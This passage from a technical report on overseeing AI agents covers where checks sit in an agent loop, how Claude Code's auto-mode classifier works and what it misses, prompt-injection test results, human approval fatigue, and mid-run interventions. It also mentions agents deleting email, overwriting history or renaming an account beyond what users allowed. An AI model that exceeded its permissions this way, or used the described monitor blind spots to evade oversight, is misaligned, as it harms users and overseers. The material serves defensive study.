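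In the benchmark's labels, the coordinator is at fault in four of those 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web-browsing one, in the other 21. The labels may still be correct, since an agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But a developer who saw only the label might try to improve the web-browsing agent and never learn that the content filter had ended the run. A trace field recording the source of the final answer would have made these runs easy to separate from the rest.

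### Monitors that share the worker's view

A second model that reads the same transcript is missing the same information, so it would probably accept the invoice agent's diagnosis. Giving it the raw search output would help more than switching to another company's model, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a verifier with the same information as the worker added little. In their own sample of 95 failures, they judged which kinds of control could have reached the error:

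| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74 |
| Explicit task requirements and limits, fixed at the start | 67 |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the actual environment | 43 |
| Rules for detecting a stalled run | 40 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38 |

The shares overlap because several controls could have addressed the same error. Claude estimated them from finished runs, and nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. The first figure may be too optimistic, since the prefix monitor also had evidence available and still missed most of the runs that had locked in.

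Checking the environment gives a monitor information that the transcript may not contain. In the run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, a monitor with its own access to the machine could have checked the current folder long before the first error message.

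## Where to intervene in a loop, and what a correction must undo

The best time to prevent damage is just before a tool runs, when the harness can still refuse the action. But if the model requested the action because of a false assumption, refusing the action doesn't correct the assumption. Interventions during runs have had mixed results in experiments. Some rescued failing runs, but in one experiment a model's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points even though the alarms were accurate.

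### Eight points in the loop

| Point | What a check can examine | What it is too late to prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task admission | Requirements, permissions and budget | Mistakes in the request that nobody notices | Plan approval in Claude Code |
| Before the model call | The context and the remaining budget | Earlier actions | Mistral Vibe's middleware |
| Before a tool runs | The exact action and its arguments | The belief behind the action | Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review |
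| After the result | Errors, implausible values, hostile text | The action's effects | Gemini CLI's hooks |
| Compaction | Whether instructions and evidence survive | Actions based on the old context | Gemini CLI's check of its own summaries |
| Handoff | The task description, or the subagent's record | On return, whatever the subagent did | Claude Code's checks on subagents |
| Stop | Test results and the final answer | Everything the run has already changed | Hermes's verify-on-stop guard |
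| Outside the process | Access to files, programs and the network | Harm within the permitted area | Codex CLI's operating-system sandbox |

Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe offer two ways to add such checks. According to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI can run hooks before and after model calls and tool calls. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, and one that runs afterward can withhold the result from the model. Mistral Vibe's middleware runs before each turn and can stop the run, start compaction or insert a message. It cannot check the next action, because the model has not chosen one yet.

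A rule in a prompt works only while it remains in the context and the model follows it. Summer Yue's instruction not to delete email may have disappeared during compaction. A hook that blocked the delete command would have kept working, because it does not depend on the model's context. Barbaste and colleagues found that rules about behaviour in harnesses were moving from prompts into configuration between April and July 2026.

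A hook covers only the route it monitors. An agent that cannot use the file-editing tool may be able to change the same file from the command line. A sandbox outside the process restricts both routes, but it cannot distinguish a correct edit from a wrong one in a folder the agent is allowed to write to.

### How Claude Code checks an action

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default. An automated check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an early version worked:

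1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier considers it again and reasons in writing.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and can look for a safer way.
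5. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or any tool results. The agent therefore cannot argue it into approving an action, and hostile text on a web page never reaches it. But the classifier also cannot check where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the agent may have found that name in a search or invented it.

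The second look made the check less disruptive but also less strict. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

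The permission check would not help with the invoice agent's wrong diagnosis. A mistaken edit to `invoice.py` is inside the project folder, so it never reaches the classifier.

Auto mode also scans tool results for hostile instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads them. When a coordinator delegates work to a subagent, the classifier compares the task with what the user asked for, because the subagent will treat the coordinator's instructions as the user's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and, if necessary, adds a warning to the result. The warning can stop the coordinator from relying on that result, but it doesn't undo actions the subagent has already taken.

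Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test, commissioned by Anthropic, that made ten attempts at each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without it was only 0.09%, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. The review step had a clearer effect in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. The test is a poor basis for ranking the two products because the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

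### Human approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

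| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| Both | 137 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the total only to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

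The testers worked in a practice environment, so people protecting their own code might pay more attention. The experiment also used obvious dangers, whereas the 17% miss rate above comes from real cases in which it was less clear what the user had permitted. All of these figures come from the company that sells the product. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that frequent approval requests protect only weakly against a rare dangerous command.

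Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People seem to examine some decisions more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. Many of these rejections are probably about design rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans.

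Users can also interrupt a run instead of approving each step. The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study says that new users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News adds that the share exceeds 40% among users with about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users therefore seem to keep overseeing the agent even when they stop approving each step. But an interruption works only if someone is watching, and it usually comes after at least one unwanted action.

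On this evidence, automated review looks like the better choice for routine commands. Human attention is more useful for plans and for rare, irreversible actions. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When an accurate alarm makes things worse

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off in a formula. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins, the success rate changes by

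*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

Intervening helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

The researchers trained a small model to predict failure and used it in two ways. In one, the harness undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the other, the harness let the action go ahead and warned the agent. The harness could intervene at most three times in a run of up to 15 actions. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, but as the previous section explained, such a score may come partly from recognising hard tasks.

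On HotpotQA, the agent model MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 35–39%, depending on the method. GLM-4.7 lost at most four points on the same questions, so the damage depended heavily on how the agent reacted. No method improved any of the three models on HotpotQA or GAIA.

The household tasks in ALFWorld were different because the agents failed most of them. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B, 89% of runs failed without help, the intervention rescued about 12% of those, and it ruined about 56% of the successful ones. The formula predicts a gain of

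0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.05,

or five points. In the full test, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. If an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks reacted in the same way, it would lose about 29 points.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it. They estimate that even perfect predictions would have added at most four to eight points, because correcting an agent mid-run also does some harm.

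The number of interventions may matter too. *AgentTether* (2026) took banking tasks that an agent had failed at first and compared giving advice only between attempts with also giving guidance during a run. With the added guidance, the agent solved 13 tasks that it had failed with advice only between attempts, but failed 3 that it had solved that way. The 13 gained tasks averaged 11.3 interventions each, and the 3 lost tasks averaged 29.3. Too many interventions may have confused the agent, but harder tasks may also have triggered more of them.

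### Interventions that gave the agent something new

Some of the most successful interventions gave the agent information or options it had not been using. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied tools that return wrong results in the expected format, such as a negative price. Their monitor learned rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, the monitor left the result in place and added a note that named the problem and listed other tools the agent could try.

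On 80 tasks with planted faults, four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed 10.9% of runs without the monitor and 28.1% with it. In a follow-up test, a warning without the list of tools had no measurable effect, and adding the list back restored the gain. A general warning with the list did about as well as one that named the exact problem, so the agents probably needed another way to proceed more than a better explanation of the problem.

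The benefit disappeared when the agents could already work around the fault. On 32 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents completed 25 both with and without the monitor. On tasks with no planted fault, false alarms helped five runs succeed and caused five others to fail. The monitor was also less reliable on kinds of error it had not learned. It found about 46% of faults based on reports of real incidents, and the success rate did not improve.

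*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that looks for the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, keeps the work before it, and redoes the rest. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6. The travel score gives partial credit, while the other two count solved tasks.

| Tasks | Ordinary ReAct (%) | The agent judges what is wrong (%) | The benchmark names the broken requirements (%) |
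|---|---|---|---|
| Planning purchases | 50.8 | 55.8 | 98.3 |
| Planning travel | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| General questions (GAIA) | 57.0 | 64.8 | 71.5 |

In the last column, the feedback came from the program that scored the answers. It listed the requirements the agent had broken but not how to meet them. Zhang and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because no deployed agent would have such feedback. The large gain on purchases suggests that the agent could usually repair a plan once told what was wrong. On GAIA, the agent often failed because it had never found the evidence it needed, so going back to an earlier step helped less.

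### Choosing where to restart

A failed run can succeed by chance when replayed, so a fair test of a correction has to compare replays with and without it. *MASIF* (2026) did this for systems with several agents by restoring the state just before a faulty step, then either keeping the step or replacing it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of seven configurations, the corrections rescued substantially more failed runs than replay alone. They had less effect in the other three, so correcting one local mistake was not always enough.

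Shen and colleagues studied when it is worth abandoning a coding run and starting over. Using the chances of success that they had measured at different steps, they estimated the effect of several restart rules on tasks that the agent sometimes solved:

| Restart rule | Estimated success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 44 |
| Restart when a fresh attempt has clearly better prospects | 57 |
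| Always restart at step 10 | 37 |
| Restart where a language model marks the first mistake | 36–41 |

Language models did badly partly because they reported mistakes in runs that were going well. The two newest judges flagged eight of ten successful runs, and restarting those would have thrown away good work. The 57% estimate assumes that the better rule would never flag a successful run.

In 240 real restarts at the points that the second rule chose, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with about 26% if it had continued. This advantage was smaller than predicted. Measuring one failed run also took an average of 331 trial continuations, so a deployed harness would need a way to find the right restart point with much less computation.

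Choosing among finished attempts avoids disrupting any of them. Besides the gain on Terminal-Bench described earlier, Rahman and colleagues used their Scout model to raise success by 2.4 points on SWE-bench, to 78.0%, and 3.1 points on BixBench, to 53.2%. This method requires several complete runs and is suitable only if an attempt has no lasting effects outside its own workspace, which rules out tasks such as making payments.

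### Why restoring the agent is often not enough

In the 95 failed team runs that Wang and colleagues studied, none of the agents' 34 responses to a problem fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. The researchers estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had also reached shared state that a local restore does not cover.

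A checkpoint also cannot detect an error, which is why the study lists checkpoints for only one run among the controls that could have caught the error. The controls that could have caught it in the most runs were those described in the previous section: an independent judge (74%), task requirements fixed at the start (67%) and a fresh check of the environment (43%). The most direct control was most often a recorded source for every stored fact (20 runs). Requiring a source could have kept out many of the facts that agents invented.

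All of these figures are Claude's judgements from reading the records, and no intervention was tested. The experiments above are a reason for caution, because a judge that finds the right evidence can still disrupt a run that was going well. The figure of 35 may also be too high for agents that send payments or messages. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so there was rarely anything to undo beyond the agents' own work.

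### Correcting one false belief

The agent from the previous section that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" shows how much a correction may have to cover. It had sent its question for Alex to another colleague, but believed it had asked Alex and kept waiting for a reply.

| Problem | If the agent waits or asks again | If the harness restores the agent's earlier state | In a full correction |
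|---|---|---|---|
| The agent believes that it asked Alex | The belief remains | The belief is gone | The context records who actually received the question |
| The agent's account has Alex's name | The name remains | The name remains | The account gets its old name back |
| A colleague has a question meant for Alex | The colleague may get it twice | The message remains | The colleague learns that it was a mistake |
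| Alex has not received the question | Alex still has not | The agent may make the same mistake again | The agent finds the right account and asks there |
| The agent can rename accounts | It still can | It still can | The agent loses that permission |

Retrying fails here because each attempt starts from the same mistaken belief that Alex is the right person. If Alex seems slow to answer, sending a reminder is reasonable, but it goes to the same wrong person. A new plan would also fail if it began with "wait for Alex's reply".

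Restoring the agent's memory removes the belief but could create a new problem. The chat system would still list the agent's account as "Alex Turner". A restored agent that searched for Alex might find its own account and would no longer know why it had that name. The correction therefore has to start outside the agent:

1. Pause the agent so that it cannot send anything else.
2. Restore the account's old name and remove the permission to change names.
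3. Check in the chat system who received the question, and tell that person about the mistake.
4. Replace the false belief in the context, and correct any summary, memory entry or task description that repeats it.
5. Let the agent find Alex's account, and check the recipient before it sends the question.
6. Save a new checkpoint, so that a later restore does not bring back the old belief.

Step 3 cannot undo the message once the colleague has read it. The best available correction for effects like this, and for payments that have already gone through, is a second action that compensates for the first. Step 4 depends on knowing where the belief has spread, which most harnesses do not record.

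### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while one that repairs a company's invoice software usually is not.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article does not prescribe a format for agents, so it does not settle whether a provider must keep the exact context of every model call.

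Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article does not generally require a person to approve every action. Given the experiment with permission requests, an approval button alone would be weak evidence of effective oversight. A stop button may not be enough either if pressing it can leave a payment sent but not recorded.

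These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI in general and does not give rules for each point in an agent loop. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, including ways to limit and monitor their access, but this request does not oblige developers to do anything.

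OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misuse of tools, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, and people who trust an agent too much. Developers can use it to look for missing checks, such as one that would stop a false memory from reaching the next session. The list is advice, although a customer could make parts of it binding in a contract.
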